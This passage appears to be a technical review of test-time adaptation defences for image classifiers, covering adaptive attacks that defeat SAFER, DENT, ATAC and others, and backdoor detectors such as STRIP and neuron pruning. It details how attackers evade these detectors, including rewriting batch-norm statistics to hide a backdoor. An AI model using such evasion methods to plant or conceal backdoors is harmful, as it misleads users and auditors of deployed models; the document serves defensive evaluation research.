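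Su and colleagues' results are compatible with this attack. Augmentation can disrupt carefully tuned pixels, but that doesn't help when the harm comes only from which images the attacker chooses.

Nguyen and Nguyen also tested Februus, a backdoor defence that Doan and colleagues proposed in 2020. It tries to remove the trigger from an image before the model classifies it. On CIFAR-10-C, it lowered the corner-patch attack's success rate from 79–93% to 51–66%. Nguyen and Nguyen did not adapt the attack to Februus, and an attack that was adapted might succeed more often. They did not report results for the wave pattern, which would probably be harder to remove because it covers the whole image.

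### SAFER against an attacker who samples its augmentations

SAFER, which combines predictions from several altered views of each image, kept its accuracy on PACS art paintings when Koziak and Guo switched to a stronger transfer attack, while TENT's fell from 5.0% to 2.7%. SAFER's accuracy also stayed above 65% at every limit on pixel changes they tried, from 2/255 to 16/255.

Both tests made the attack stronger but did not make it adaptive, because the attacker still computed the images on a separate model and ignored SAFER's augmentations. The paper's supplement includes an adaptive test, in which the attacker uses the deployed model and averages each gradient over new random samples of SAFER's augmentations.

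| Attack on art paintings | Accuracy of SAFER and two variants |
|---|---|
| Transfer attack that ignores SAFER | 73% (standard SAFER) |
| Adaptive attack, 1 sample per step | 13–18% |
| Adaptive attack, 4 samples per step | 6–9% |
| Adaptive attack, 8 samples per step | 6–7% |

(The supplement gives 80–84% as the starting point for the adaptive test and labels it as the ordinary transfer attack. That range is close to SAFER's accuracy with no attack, so the table uses the 73% that the paper reports elsewhere.)

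TENT without SAFER scored about 1–2% in the same test, so SAFER gave almost no protection. The two variants, one that averages the views equally and one that gives more weight to the original image, did about as badly as standard SAFER. Koziak and Guo conclude that the weakness lies in the random augmentation, not in how the views are weighted. They describe SAFER's protection as limited to transfer attacks, which fits their evidence.

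The adaptive attacker knew the augmentations and had access to the deployed model, while the transfer attacker had neither advantage. The steep fall to 13–18% combines the effects of both. Only the further fall to 6–7% comes from averaging over more samples. An attacker on a shared service is more likely to know the published defence than the current weights, so a useful next test would be an attack built on a separate model that averages over SAFER's augmentations.

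### Is there a defence with a proven guarantee?

An empirical test can't rule out a better attack, so a proof would be more reassuring. For a shared service, the most useful guarantee would be that a victim's prediction stays the same whatever the attacker does with up to $m$ of the other inputs. MedBN's theorem is weaker, because it limits how far one median can move but doesn't rule out that the resulting shifts change the model's final prediction.

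Existing certified methods mostly address a different problem, in which the attacker alters the image being classified. One common approach is randomised smoothing. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has a probability of at least $p$ (above one half), no change to the image with a Euclidean length below

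$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma$ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, for example, $R$ is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) extended such guarantees to models that adjust to each input in several steps. Its model can use a noisy version of the image to choose a mask, then classify the masked image. Because each step depends on the result of the previous one, an attacker might mislead the first step to spoil the next. The paper bounded the combined effect with tools from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one change in the data can affect a result. On ImageNet, the method raised certified accuracy by up to 1.6 percentage points over standard smoothing.

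This guarantee covers only limited changes to the input being classified, so it does not protect against an attacker who leaves the victim's image alone and changes the model through other inputs.

*Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2021) combines smoothing with batch normalisation. The operator chooses a large, varied set of clean images, adds Gaussian noise, and recomputes the batch-norm statistics so that the model works better on noisy inputs. The operator then freezes the model and certifies its predictions by smoothing. The statistics don't depend on users' images, so users can't poison them, but the model also doesn't adjust when the distribution of those images shifts.

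A frozen model meets the stronger guarantee for any number of malicious inputs, and so does a model that resets fully after each input, as MEMO does. None of the defences that let users share batch statistics or parameter updates has a comparable proof.

### The strongest test of each defence

In the table, "No" means that a defence has not been tested against an attack designed to defeat it, so any good results for it are provisional.

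| Defence | Attack designed for it? | Strongest test so far | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy filter (EATA) | Yes | Su and colleagues: low-entropy poison, half the stream | Benign error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 18.0% to 45.2%, above a frozen model's 43.8% |
| Mixed statistics | No | Rifat and colleagues: white-box, 20% of the batch | Benign error of 34–35% with 80% training statistics |
| Running average of statistics | No | Park and colleagues: white-box, 20% of the batch | 18% success on one victim; untested against an attack planned over many batches |
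| MedBN | Yes | Rifat and colleagues at 20% of the batch; Nguyen and Nguyen at 50% | "Largely ineffective" at 20%; 72–84% success at 50% |
| MedBN with a robust spread (MAD) | No | Park and colleagues: white-box, 20% of the batch | 3% success on one CIFAR-10-C victim; untested with inputs computed on ordinary batch normalisation |
| Sharpness-aware updates (SAR) | No | Nguyen and Nguyen: trigger attack, 50% of the batch | 92% average success |
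| Adversarial training | Yes | Rifat and colleagues: white-box, 20% of the batch; Wu and colleagues: 16% of the batch | Added 2–4 points of error on CIFAR-10-C; over 70% success on one ImageNet-C victim |
| Averaged weights (CoTTA) | Partly | Nguyen and Nguyen: altered malicious images, 50% of the batch | 41% success; untested against an attack optimised for it |
| Augmented copies during adaptation | No | Su and colleagues: separate poisoned batches | Benign error of 20–24% with an entropy filter; untested against an attack that averages over the copies |
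| Trigger removal (Februus) | No | Nguyen and Nguyen: corner patches, 50% of the batch | 51–66% success |
| JPEG compression | No | Koziak and Guo: transfer attack | 76% accuracy on altered images; untested with TTA against an attacker who allows for compression |
| SAFER | Yes | Koziak and Guo: gradient averaged over its augmentations | 6–7% accuracy on altered images; protection of other users untested |
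| Frozen model, or a full reset after each input | Not needed | Follows from the design | Other users' inputs cannot change a prediction |

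## Can adapting at test time protect a model from adversarial inputs?

Other users' inputs don't affect a frozen model's predictions, but an attacker can still make it misclassify an image by altering that image. Some researchers have proposed test-time adaptation as a defence against this older kind of attack. They treat the attacker's changes as another distribution shift, which the model might adjust to as it adjusts to fog.

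The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of altered images that a model still classifies correctly. Unless stated otherwise, the attacker in the results below can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its full range. Adaptation has to beat the robust accuracy of the base model, which is the same network without adaptation.

### Two defences and their first results

Wang, Ju and colleagues proposed DENT (defensive entropy minimisation) in 2021. As Chen and colleagues describe it, DENT changes only the scales and shifts of the batch-norm layers, as TENT does, but gives each image its own set. It takes six optimisation steps and then returns to the original parameters before the next batch. For a batch of $b$ images with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_b$, its objective amounts to minimising

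$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} H(p_i) \;-\; H(\bar{p}),$$

where $H$ is the prediction entropy and $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction over the batch. The first term rewards confident predictions. The second rewards variety, so DENT cannot lower the loss by giving every image the same label.

The paper that introduced DENT reports that adding it to adversarially trained models raised their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points against AutoAttack, the standard combination of four attacks. But DENT lowers the entropy of the model's predictions without using true labels, so if an attacker has already made the model confident in a wrong label, it tends to reinforce the mistake.

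Lo and Patel (2024), in *Adaptive Batch Normalization Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, avoid optimisation at test time. Their defence passes each image through two networks, the target model that classifies it and a frozen substitute model trained on a different dataset. After each block of layers, the target model takes its batch-norm statistics from the substitute:

$$z_t' = \gamma_s\left[\sigma(z_s)\,\frac{z_t - \mu(z_t)}{\sigma(z_t)} + \mu(z_s)\right] + \beta_s .$$

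Here $z_t$ and $z_s$ are the activations of the target and substitute models, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their mean and standard deviation. The scale $\gamma_s$ and shift $\beta_s$ also depend on the substitute's activations. Lo and Patel expect the substitute's statistics to stay fairly clean because the attacker concentrates on fooling the target model.

If an attack adds 2 to every activation in one of the target's channels, the mean also rises by 2, so subtracting the mean removes the change. The formula also cancels an attack that doubles every activation. However, an attacker can change which positions in the channel are high and which are low without changing the mean or the spread, and the formula does not remove that change.

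Lo and Patel's tests used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and clips them to the permitted range. The attacker had full access to both networks.

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.4% | 0.0% | 2 |
| Adaptive batch-norm network | 87.5% | 31.5% | 3 |
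| Adversarial training | 83.3% | 51.6% | 12 |

The adaptive network takes less compute to train than the adversarially trained one and is more accurate on unaltered images, but it is much less robust. It did better against an attack that covers a tenth of each video frame with a printable patch. On UCF-101, a collection of human-action videos, its robust accuracy was 24.4%, compared with 13.6% for an adversarially trained model and 7.0% for an undefended one.

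All these attacks ran for only five steps. Every step of the defence is differentiable, so it has no obvious source of gradient masking, but a longer attack could lower the 31.5% further.

### Does the defender gain by moving second?

There is a theoretical reason to hope that adaptation helps. The designer of a frozen model must commit to it before the attacker chooses the altered images, whereas an adapting model can respond to them. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, analyse this as a game. Let $F$ be the model, $V'$ the altered test images with their true labels, and $L(F, V')$ the model's loss on them. Then

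$$\max_{V'} \min_{F} L(F, V') \;\le\; \min_{F} \max_{V'} L(F, V') .$$

The right side is the minimax form, in which the defender picks the model with the smallest worst-case loss and the attacker then does as much damage to it as possible. The left side is the maximin form, in which the attacker moves first and the defender picks the best model for those images. The defender can't do worse on the left, because they can still pick the model chosen on the right.

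The gain can be large. Suppose the defender has two models, and the attacker can alter an image in two ways. Model A fails only on the first alteration, and model B only on the second. If the defender commits to a model first, the attacker can always choose the alteration that model fails on, but a defender who sees the alteration before choosing can always pick the model that handles it.

But the left side assumes that the defender can find the best model, and the loss $L$ depends on true labels that a real defender doesn't have. The same 2021 paper shows that if the class of models is flexible enough, the left side is zero in binary classification, since some model fits any batch perfectly. The result doesn't show how to find that model from the images alone.

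The defender also chooses the adaptation method in advance. If $\Gamma$ is that method and $U'$ the altered images without their labels, an attacker who knows $\Gamma$ solves

$$\max_{V'} L\big(\Gamma(U'),\, V'\big) .$$

The defender therefore still commits first, to a method instead of a model. The attacker can predict all of the defender's choices except random ones made after the images arrive.

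Chen and colleagues prove that adaptation can help in one artificial problem. The data form two clouds in a high-dimensional space, one for each label, and the training set is too small to locate the clouds' centres accurately. For a small number $\nu$, any classifier fixed in advance has an expected error of at least $(1-\nu)/2$, while an adapting one can achieve an error of at most $\nu$. With $\nu$ = 0.01, these bounds are at least 49.5% for the fixed classifier and at most 1% for the adapting one.

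The successful method builds two classifiers for each altered point, one that firmly labels it positive and one that firmly labels it negative. It tests both on held-out labelled training examples and uses the one that makes fewer errors. The method needs labelled data at test time, which TENT and DENT do not use, so the theorem offers little support for minimising entropy.

### Attacking every model the defence has produced

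The team's later paper, from 2021 and published at ICLR 2022, tests real defences with the greedy model-space attack. It rests on the observation that images which fool one model often fool similar ones. The attacker simulates the defence and works in rounds:

1. Alter the test images to fool the base model, $F_0$.
2. Run the defence on those images to get an adapted model, $F_1$.
3. Start again from the clean images and alter them to fool $F_0$ and $F_1$ together, then run the defence to get $F_2$.
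4. Continue in this way, adding each new model to the set.
5. Submit the images from whichever round did the most damage to the model that the defence produced in response.

In round $i$ (counting from 0), one version of the attack maximises the average loss over all the models so far:

$$\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i} L(F_j, V') .$$

A second version maximises the loss on whichever model the images currently fool least. A simpler method, the fixed-point attack, uses only the latest model.

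Chen and colleagues tried the greedy attack on several defences. Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC), from 2020, fine-tunes the model for each test image on the 1,024 most similar training examples, some of them deliberately altered. Domain-adversarial training, originally a way of adapting to a new type of data, trains a new model on the labelled training set and the unlabelled test batch together. A second network learns to predict from the model's features which set an image came from, while the model learns features that make the two sets hard to distinguish.

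The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the transfer column, the attacker ran AutoAttack on a frozen model and submitted the resulting images to the defence.

| Defence | Frozen model | Defence, transfer attack | Defence, fixed-point attack | Defence, greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary base model | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained base model | 44.3% | 77.9% | 40.8% | 39.6% |
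| Domain-adversarial training | 0.0% | 66.6% | 54.0% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial retraining for each test batch | 45.3% | 72.1% | 58.6% | 54.1% |

RMC lost almost all its apparent robustness with an ordinary base model, and made an adversarially trained one worse. The earlier results contained a warning sign, since a PGD transfer attack raised RMC's accuracy with the ordinary base model from 93.1% on unaltered images to 97.6%.

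Domain-adversarial training looked more promising, since it kept more than half its accuracy under the fixed-point attack without any adversarial training. The greedy attack then reduced it to 5.5%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 6.2%. (The team's earlier paper gives much lower CIFAR-10 figures for the same idea, including 8.6% under the fixed-point attack.)

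Only the last defence in the table stayed clearly above its frozen counterpart. When a test batch arrives, this defence trains a new model from scratch by adversarial training, with fresh random choices. The attacker trained ten such models and optimised the images against all of them, but the images transferred poorly to the model the defence then trained.

Chen and colleagues attribute the 9-point gain to this private randomness. The gain is therefore better evidence for keeping the current model secret than for learning from test inputs. The frozen model's test was also harder, because the attacker could see its weights. The method takes too much computation for most services, since each new CIFAR-10 model needs 110 passes through the training set.

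The 2021 paper also combined adversarial training with matching the features of training and test images, which raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.1% to 53.5%. Its models also use fresh random choices, so it is unclear how much the matching contributes.

URejectron, another defence in the later study, learns to refuse suspicious inputs instead of correcting its predictions. It has theoretical guarantees for simple classes of models. When tested with a deep network on German traffic signs, it accepted some slightly altered images that the network misclassified. It also rejected harmless images that were a little brighter than usual.

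### How DENT's gain disappeared

Chen and colleagues tested DENT on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with seven adversarially trained base models, one in each row below. The second column shows results from repeating the original test, in which AutoAttack ran directly on the adapting model. For the third column, AutoAttack ran on the base model, and the attacker then used the resulting images against the adapting model. The last column gives DENT's lowest accuracy under the team's own attacks.

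| Base model alone | DENT, original test | DENT, AutoAttack transfer | DENT, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.0% | 78.8% | 64.4% | 59.3% |
| 57.3% | 80.1% | 61.7% | 58.4% |
| 54.9% | 76.5% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 53.6% | 75.9% | 61.3% | 55.8% |
| 51.8% | 77.2% | 58.4% | 54.2% |
| 42.4% | 69.7% | 48.9% | 44.1% |
| 39.7% | 62.8% | 44.8% | 39.1% |

DENT appeared to add 21 to 27 points of accuracy in the original test. Under the strongest attack, the change ranged from −0.6 to +2.4 points. Each accuracy was measured on 1,000 images and has a margin of error of about 3 points, so these small changes could easily be chance.

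Against DENT, ordinary PGD on the base model worked about as well as the greedy method, if the attacker used it to find confident mistakes. For each image, the researchers ran PGD 14 times, five times towards any wrong answer and once towards each of the nine wrong classes. They kept the version that gave a wrong class the highest probability, because DENT was then unlikely to reverse the mistake.

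AutoAttack, by contrast, does not try to make a mistake more confident once it has found one, as Croce and colleagues point out. By default, it also returns the original image if the attack fails or the model already misclassifies that image, so most of the images a tester transfers from a robust base model are unaltered. This default inflated the measured accuracy of another defence, which adds a layer meant to settle into a stable state. Its accuracy was 60.9% on AutoAttack's transferred images but 52.2% when the attacker transferred the highest-loss version of every image. The base model scored 53.9%.

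### Nine more defences against their own base models

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that optimise or iterate at test time, but not DENT. Most "purify" the image by adjusting its pixels before classification, while two adjust the network's internal activations. The table gives each defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and how long it takes to classify an image, relative to the base model.

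| What the defence does | Reported | Re-tested | Base model | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer that settles into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects activations towards typical patterns (2/255) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Alters the image to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alters the image to raise confidence in the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
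| Alters the image until two augmented copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Alters the image until a detector rates it as clean (jointly trained) | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Alters the image until a detector rates it as clean (added afterwards) | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Alters the image using comparisons with other images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

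(For the second defence, 34.5% is the accuracy that Croce and colleagues obtained when they repeated the original test. Its designers had reported 50%.)

Five of the base models were already robust. Adaptation made four of them slightly worse and left the fifth unchanged. The other four defences improved their base models, with a substantial gain of 34 points for the generative model. But all four remained far less robust than ordinary adversarial training, which needs no extra computation when the model is in use.

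A gain in robustness can be illusory, as with the defence that alters an image to raise the model's confidence in the class it already predicts. Apart from numerical errors, this can't change the prediction. It does make the slope that an attacker follows nearly flat, because the model becomes almost certain everywhere. When Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the predicted label, the defended and undefended models both scored 66.6%. Adversarial images computed on the base model reduced both to 63.7%.

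The defence that compares augmented copies had shown a different warning sign in its original tests, where a one-step attack often beat a many-step one. Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients from all the intermediate images the purification produced, so that the attack pushed every stage towards a mistake. After 1,000 steps, robust accuracy fell from 51.0% to 3.7%.

### Correcting CLIP's features: TTC and ATAC

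Later defences protect CLIP, a model that matches images with text, at test time because adversarial training takes a lot of compute at its scale. Xing, Zhao and Sebe proposed test-time counterattacks (TTC) in 2025. TTC alters the incoming image again to move its features as far as possible from where the attack put them. This may remove the attacker's influence, but the objective doesn't steer the image towards the correct meaning.

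ATAC, published in November 2025, tries to estimate the right direction. Su and Balogh make five copies of each image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. If $f$ is the image's feature vector and $f_i$ that of copy $i$, ATAC computes

$$d_i = f - f_i, \qquad \bar{d} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} d_i, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\cos(d_i, \bar{d}) .$$

The score $\tau$ is high when all the differences point the same way, which Su and Balogh found to be typical of attacked images. If $\tau$ exceeds 0.85, ATAC replaces $f$ with $f + 7\bar{d}$ and rescales the result to its usual length. (As printed, this moves the features away from those of the copies, although the paper's explanation suggests a move towards them. The sign may be a misprint.)

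Under ordinary PGD with changes of up to 4/255, ATAC averaged 80.9% robust accuracy on 13 datasets, compared with 19.7% for TTC and 0.1% for undefended CLIP. ATAC was less accurate on unaltered images, at 60.2%, which is another sign that it relies on a direction that the attack creates.

Su and Balogh's "lure" attack is the adaptive attack that rewards a high score. They also designed an "avoid" attack, which keeps the differences scattered so that ATAC leaves the features alone, and ran corresponding attacks on TTC. The table shows average robust accuracy on six datasets.

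| Defence | Ordinary PGD | Lure attack | Avoid attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| ATAC | 79.7% | 7.7% | 24.6% |

(These averages come from the paper's results for each dataset. Its own printed averages differ slightly, for example 76.7% and 7.2% for ATAC under ordinary PGD and the lure attack.)

The avoid attack is weaker because its two aims conflict. Raising the loss tends to make the differences line up, which triggers the correction. An attacker who tried both attacks on each image and kept the better result would leave ATAC with at most 7.7% accuracy.

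Su and Balogh call ATAC's remaining robustness "nontrivial", and it is higher than TTC's. They also count the attacker's extra computation as an advantage, but the attack takes only 0.65 seconds per image, compared with about 0.15 for TTC. Neither defence would be much use against an attacker who had read its paper and downloaded CLIP, which is publicly available. SAFER's accuracy fell to a similar level once the attacker accounted for its random views.

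### Does the defence expose other users?

An operator who adopts one of these defences should also check whether it lets inputs affect one another. RMC keeps its changes from one image to the next, so an attacker's image could affect later predictions for other users. Chen and colleagues attacked every image in the stream, so their tests do not measure this effect on benign users.

DENT resets after each batch, which prevents lasting damage. But the variety term in its objective uses the batch's average prediction, so each image's update still depends on the rest of the batch. Chen and colleagues report that an attacker who can collect many images and choose the order in which to submit them defeats DENT completely. Because DENT resets, the order can affect the result only by determining which images share a batch.

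The image-comparison defence in Croce and colleagues' study similarly depends on other images in the batch, because its published code compares each image with them. Under a transfer attack, the defence appeared to improve on its base model by 4.5 points, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers used separate comparison images that the attacker couldn't see or alter.

ATAC avoids the problem because it leaves CLIP's weights fixed and corrects each image using only copies of that image.

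## Can entropy or batch-norm statistics expose a backdoor already in the model?

If an attacker planted a backdoor during training, resetting the model does not remove it. A company that downloads such a model will probably see normal accuracy in its own tests, which don't contain the trigger. The company doesn't know the trigger and usually doesn't have the poisoned training data. It has only the model, the inputs that users send and perhaps a few clean images.

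### STRIP: low entropy as an alarm

A typical trigger works on any image, so it should keep working when the rest of the image changes. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built a detector on this property. For each incoming image, it follows four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the image and blend each with a different clean image, drawn at random from a held-out set.
2. Classify the blended copies and compute the prediction entropy of each.
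3. Average the $N$ entropies.
4. Flag the original image if the average is at or below a threshold.

Suppose a user submits a handwritten 8. Blending it with other digits, such as a 5, a 3 and a 0, makes it hard to read and the model's predictions uncertain. If the 8 carries a trigger for the label 7, the model still predicts 7 with high confidence after the blending.

The defender has no triggered images to calibrate against, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. Gao and colleagues run the same procedure on clean images, fit a normal distribution to the scores and choose the percentile that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms. For one CIFAR-10 model, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore puts the threshold at about 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27. (These entropies use base-2 logarithms, so the maximum for ten classes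 is 3.32.)

The table shows the share of triggered images that STRIP missed at that false-alarm rate, with 100 blended copies per image.

| Dataset and trigger | Threshold | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, small square | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST digits, large heart | 0.024 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 0.38 | 0% |
| German traffic signs, small trigger | 0.081 | 0% |

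STRIP needs only the model's output probabilities. On traffic signs, ten copies were enough, and the check took 6.1 milliseconds on top of the usual 4.6. It also caught almost every trigger that was 90% transparent. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) applies the same procedure to other kinds of data.

Gao and colleagues describe the score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but their formula averages the entropy of each separate prediction. A model that confidently gave every blended copy a different label would therefore still get a low score. This may help explain the weaker result on MNIST, where even clean images had a mean score of only 0.20. Computing the entropy of the average prediction would capture disagreement between copies.

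Entropy filters in test-time adaptation, such as EATA's, treat low-entropy predictions as reliable and learn from them, while STRIP flags images whose predictions stay low-entropy after blending. A clean image can pass both tests because its entropy can be low on its own and high after blending. But a triggered image usually has low entropy in both cases, so EATA's entropy test would accept the images that STRIP is designed to flag.

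### Triggers that break STRIP's assumption

An attacker can tie the trigger to particular classes. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model in which the trigger turned images from seven source classes into "horse" 98.2% of the time, but worked on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Such a backdoor depends on the image's content as well as the trigger, and STRIP's blending disturbs that content. Clean and triggered images still had visibly different entropy distributions, but a defender without triggered examples can't tell where to set the entropy threshold. Gao and colleagues accept that STRIP is not effective against such triggers.

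They also tested an adaptive attack. During training, the attacker blends triggered images with clean ones and gives the blends random labels, so the model learns to be uncertain about them. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, and triggered images had entropy similar to that of clean images after blending. However, the entropy of clean images rose from a typical value of about 1.1 to above 3.0, close to the maximum, which a defender who checked the clean scores would notice.

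*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removes that clue by adding two terms to the training loss that penalise any shift from the original entropy distribution. After retraining, blended clean and triggered images had almost identical entropy distributions, both similar to the original. This lowered clean accuracy from 99.1% to 97.4% and the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to 95.2%. A buyer who had never seen the clean model would have little reason to notice the loss of accuracy.

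Later attacks have also evaded STRIP. *IPBA* (2025) describes a backdoor with an almost invisible trigger, and no STRIP threshold separates its triggered inputs from clean ones. STRIP is therefore useful against a fixed trigger that works on every image, but an attacker who trains the model and knows about STRIP can evade it.

### Pruning neurons with unusual activations

Another approach is to find the part of the model that responds to the trigger and remove it. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) proposed recording each neuron's average activation on clean images and pruning the neurons that stay dormant, stopping when accuracy falls too far. The same paper describes a "pruning-aware" attack, in which the attacker anticipates this kind of defence.

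Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, look for more specific evidence in individual neurons, meaning single channels of a convolutional layer. A neuron's values before the activation function roughly follow a bell curve over many clean images. If the neuron responds to the trigger, its values on poisoned images form a second bell curve some distance from the first.

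Their first score is the differential entropy of a neuron's values over the training set,

$$h = -\int p(z) \log p(z)\, dz ,$$

after rescaling the values to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This entropy describes how one neuron's values are distributed over many images, so it is different from prediction entropy. Among all distributions with a variance of 1, the normal distribution has the highest differential entropy, 1.42. Suppose 10% of the training images are poisoned and shift a neuron by five standard deviations. The two-part distribution then has an entropy of about 1.15 after rescaling, so the neuron stands out as unusually low.

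Using this score requires the poisoned training set, because a second bell curve appears only if some of the images contain the trigger. It therefore suits someone who trained a model on untrusted data, but not someone who downloaded a finished one.

The second score needs only the model and some clean images. During training, a batch-norm layer stores the mean $\tilde\mu$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ of all the data, including the poisoned images. The defender measures $\mu$ and $\sigma$ on clean images and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

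$$D = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2} .$$

In the same example, the clean values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored standard deviation is 1.80. This gives $D$ = 0.59 + 0.19 − 0.50 = 0.28. A neuron that ignores the trigger has a $D$ of about zero.

With either score, the defender prunes neurons whose score is more than a set number of standard deviations from their layer's average. The threshold is three standard deviations on CIFAR-10 and four on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes. Zheng and colleagues tested seven backdoor attacks on each dataset, with 10% of the training images poisoned. The table shows the range of attack success rates.

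| Dataset | Before pruning | Entropy score | Batch-norm score | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9–100% | 0.6–8.9% | 0.6–7.0% | 0.9 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.6–100% | 0.02–17.1% | 0.01–23.8% | 2.3 points |

(The paper's text puts every CIFAR-10 result below 1%, but its detailed results show this for only four of the seven attacks with the entropy score and two with the batch-norm score.)

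On Tiny-ImageNet, a trigger that imitates a reflection in glass was the hardest to remove, while all the other attacks fell to 1.6% or less. Computing the batch-norm score took only 0.39 seconds on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and ten clean images were enough for three attacks.

### How an attacker can hide those neurons

The simplest way to weaken both scores is to poison fewer images. If only 1% of the training images shift the neuron in the example, $D$ falls from 0.28 to 0.012. In CIFAR-10 tests at this rate, pruning still worked against most attacks, but the reflection trigger kept a success rate of 21–24%.

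The pruning rule also can't remove more than a tenth of a layer's neurons, because at most a tenth of any set of numbers can lie three or more standard deviations above their average. An attacker who spread the backdoor evenly over a larger share of the neurons could keep all of them below the threshold.

An attacker who supplies the finished model can defeat the batch-norm score completely by replacing the stored statistics. Suppose the attacker measures the clean values $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and writes them into the layer in place of $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$. Changing the learned scale and shift to

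$$\gamma' = \gamma\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}, \qquad \beta' = \beta + \gamma\,\frac{\mu - \tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}$$

leaves the layer's output exactly as it was (ignoring the small constant $\varepsilon$). The backdoor works as before, but the stored statistics now match the clean images and $D$ is zero. The entropy score doesn't use stored statistics, so this change cannot fool it. But a company that downloaded the model lacks the training data which that score needs. The only score it can compute is therefore one that a malicious supplier can falsify.

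Zheng and colleagues also tested their methods on two published attacks that train a model to give clean and triggered images similar features. Without pruning, both attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. Pruning with the batch-norm score reduced their success rates to 36% and 37%, and pruning with the entropy score reduced them to 3% and 25%, so the defence still helped but no longer removed the backdoor.

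*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) achieved a similar effect by changing only the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to some images but keeps their correct labels, which stops the model from relying on the trigger alone. The training images carry weak or partial versions of the trigger, and the attacker uses the full version after deployment.

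They tested two such attacks on CIFAR-10 against four defences that look for separate clusters of clean and poisoned images in the model's features. The strongest defence, SPECTRE, had removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in six earlier attacks. It removed only 6.9% in one of the new attacks, which still had a 69.0% success rate after retraining, and none in the other, which had a 94.8% success rate. The attacks were noticeably easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150.

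The attacks probably weaken both STRIP and Zheng and colleagues' pruning, though these experiments tested neither. A trigger that depends partly on the rest of the image is less likely to survive STRIP's blending. In the attacks that defeated SPECTRE, fewer than 1% of the training images carried a trigger, usually a faint or partial one, so the shift in the batch-norm statistics would be small.

### Repairing a model with its users' inputs

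A defender without clean images can still learn about the attack from triggered inputs, which contain evidence that clean ones lack. *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing* (Guan, Liang and He, 2023) uses a batch of 100 unlabelled inputs, about ten of which carry the trigger, to repair the model in two steps.

The detection step considers one image at a time. It temporarily prunes the neurons that are most active on that image, leaving out those that matter most to the model's ordinary predictions, and counts how many predictions in the whole batch change:

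$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{100} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{prediction}_i \ne \text{prediction after pruning}_i\big] .$$

If the image contains the trigger, this pruning tends to disable the backdoor, so the predictions for the other triggered images change too. For example, if pruning for a clean image changes five predictions, pruning for a triggered one might change those five and the predictions for all ten triggered images, giving a score of 15. The method treats the six images with the highest scores as triggered.

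The repair step uses Shapley values, a method from game theory, to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the attack and to normal accuracy. A neuron's Shapley value is its average contribution across many possible groups of neurons. The method permanently prunes neurons that contribute a lot to the suspected backdoor and little to the other predictions. Since the inputs have no labels, it uses the model's original predictions as labels.

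The table gives averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Network and dataset | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 88.2% → 2.3% | 92.3% → 89.7% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 85.4% → 2.6% | 89.9% → 87.6% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 99.0% → 2.1% | 54.3% → 50.1% |

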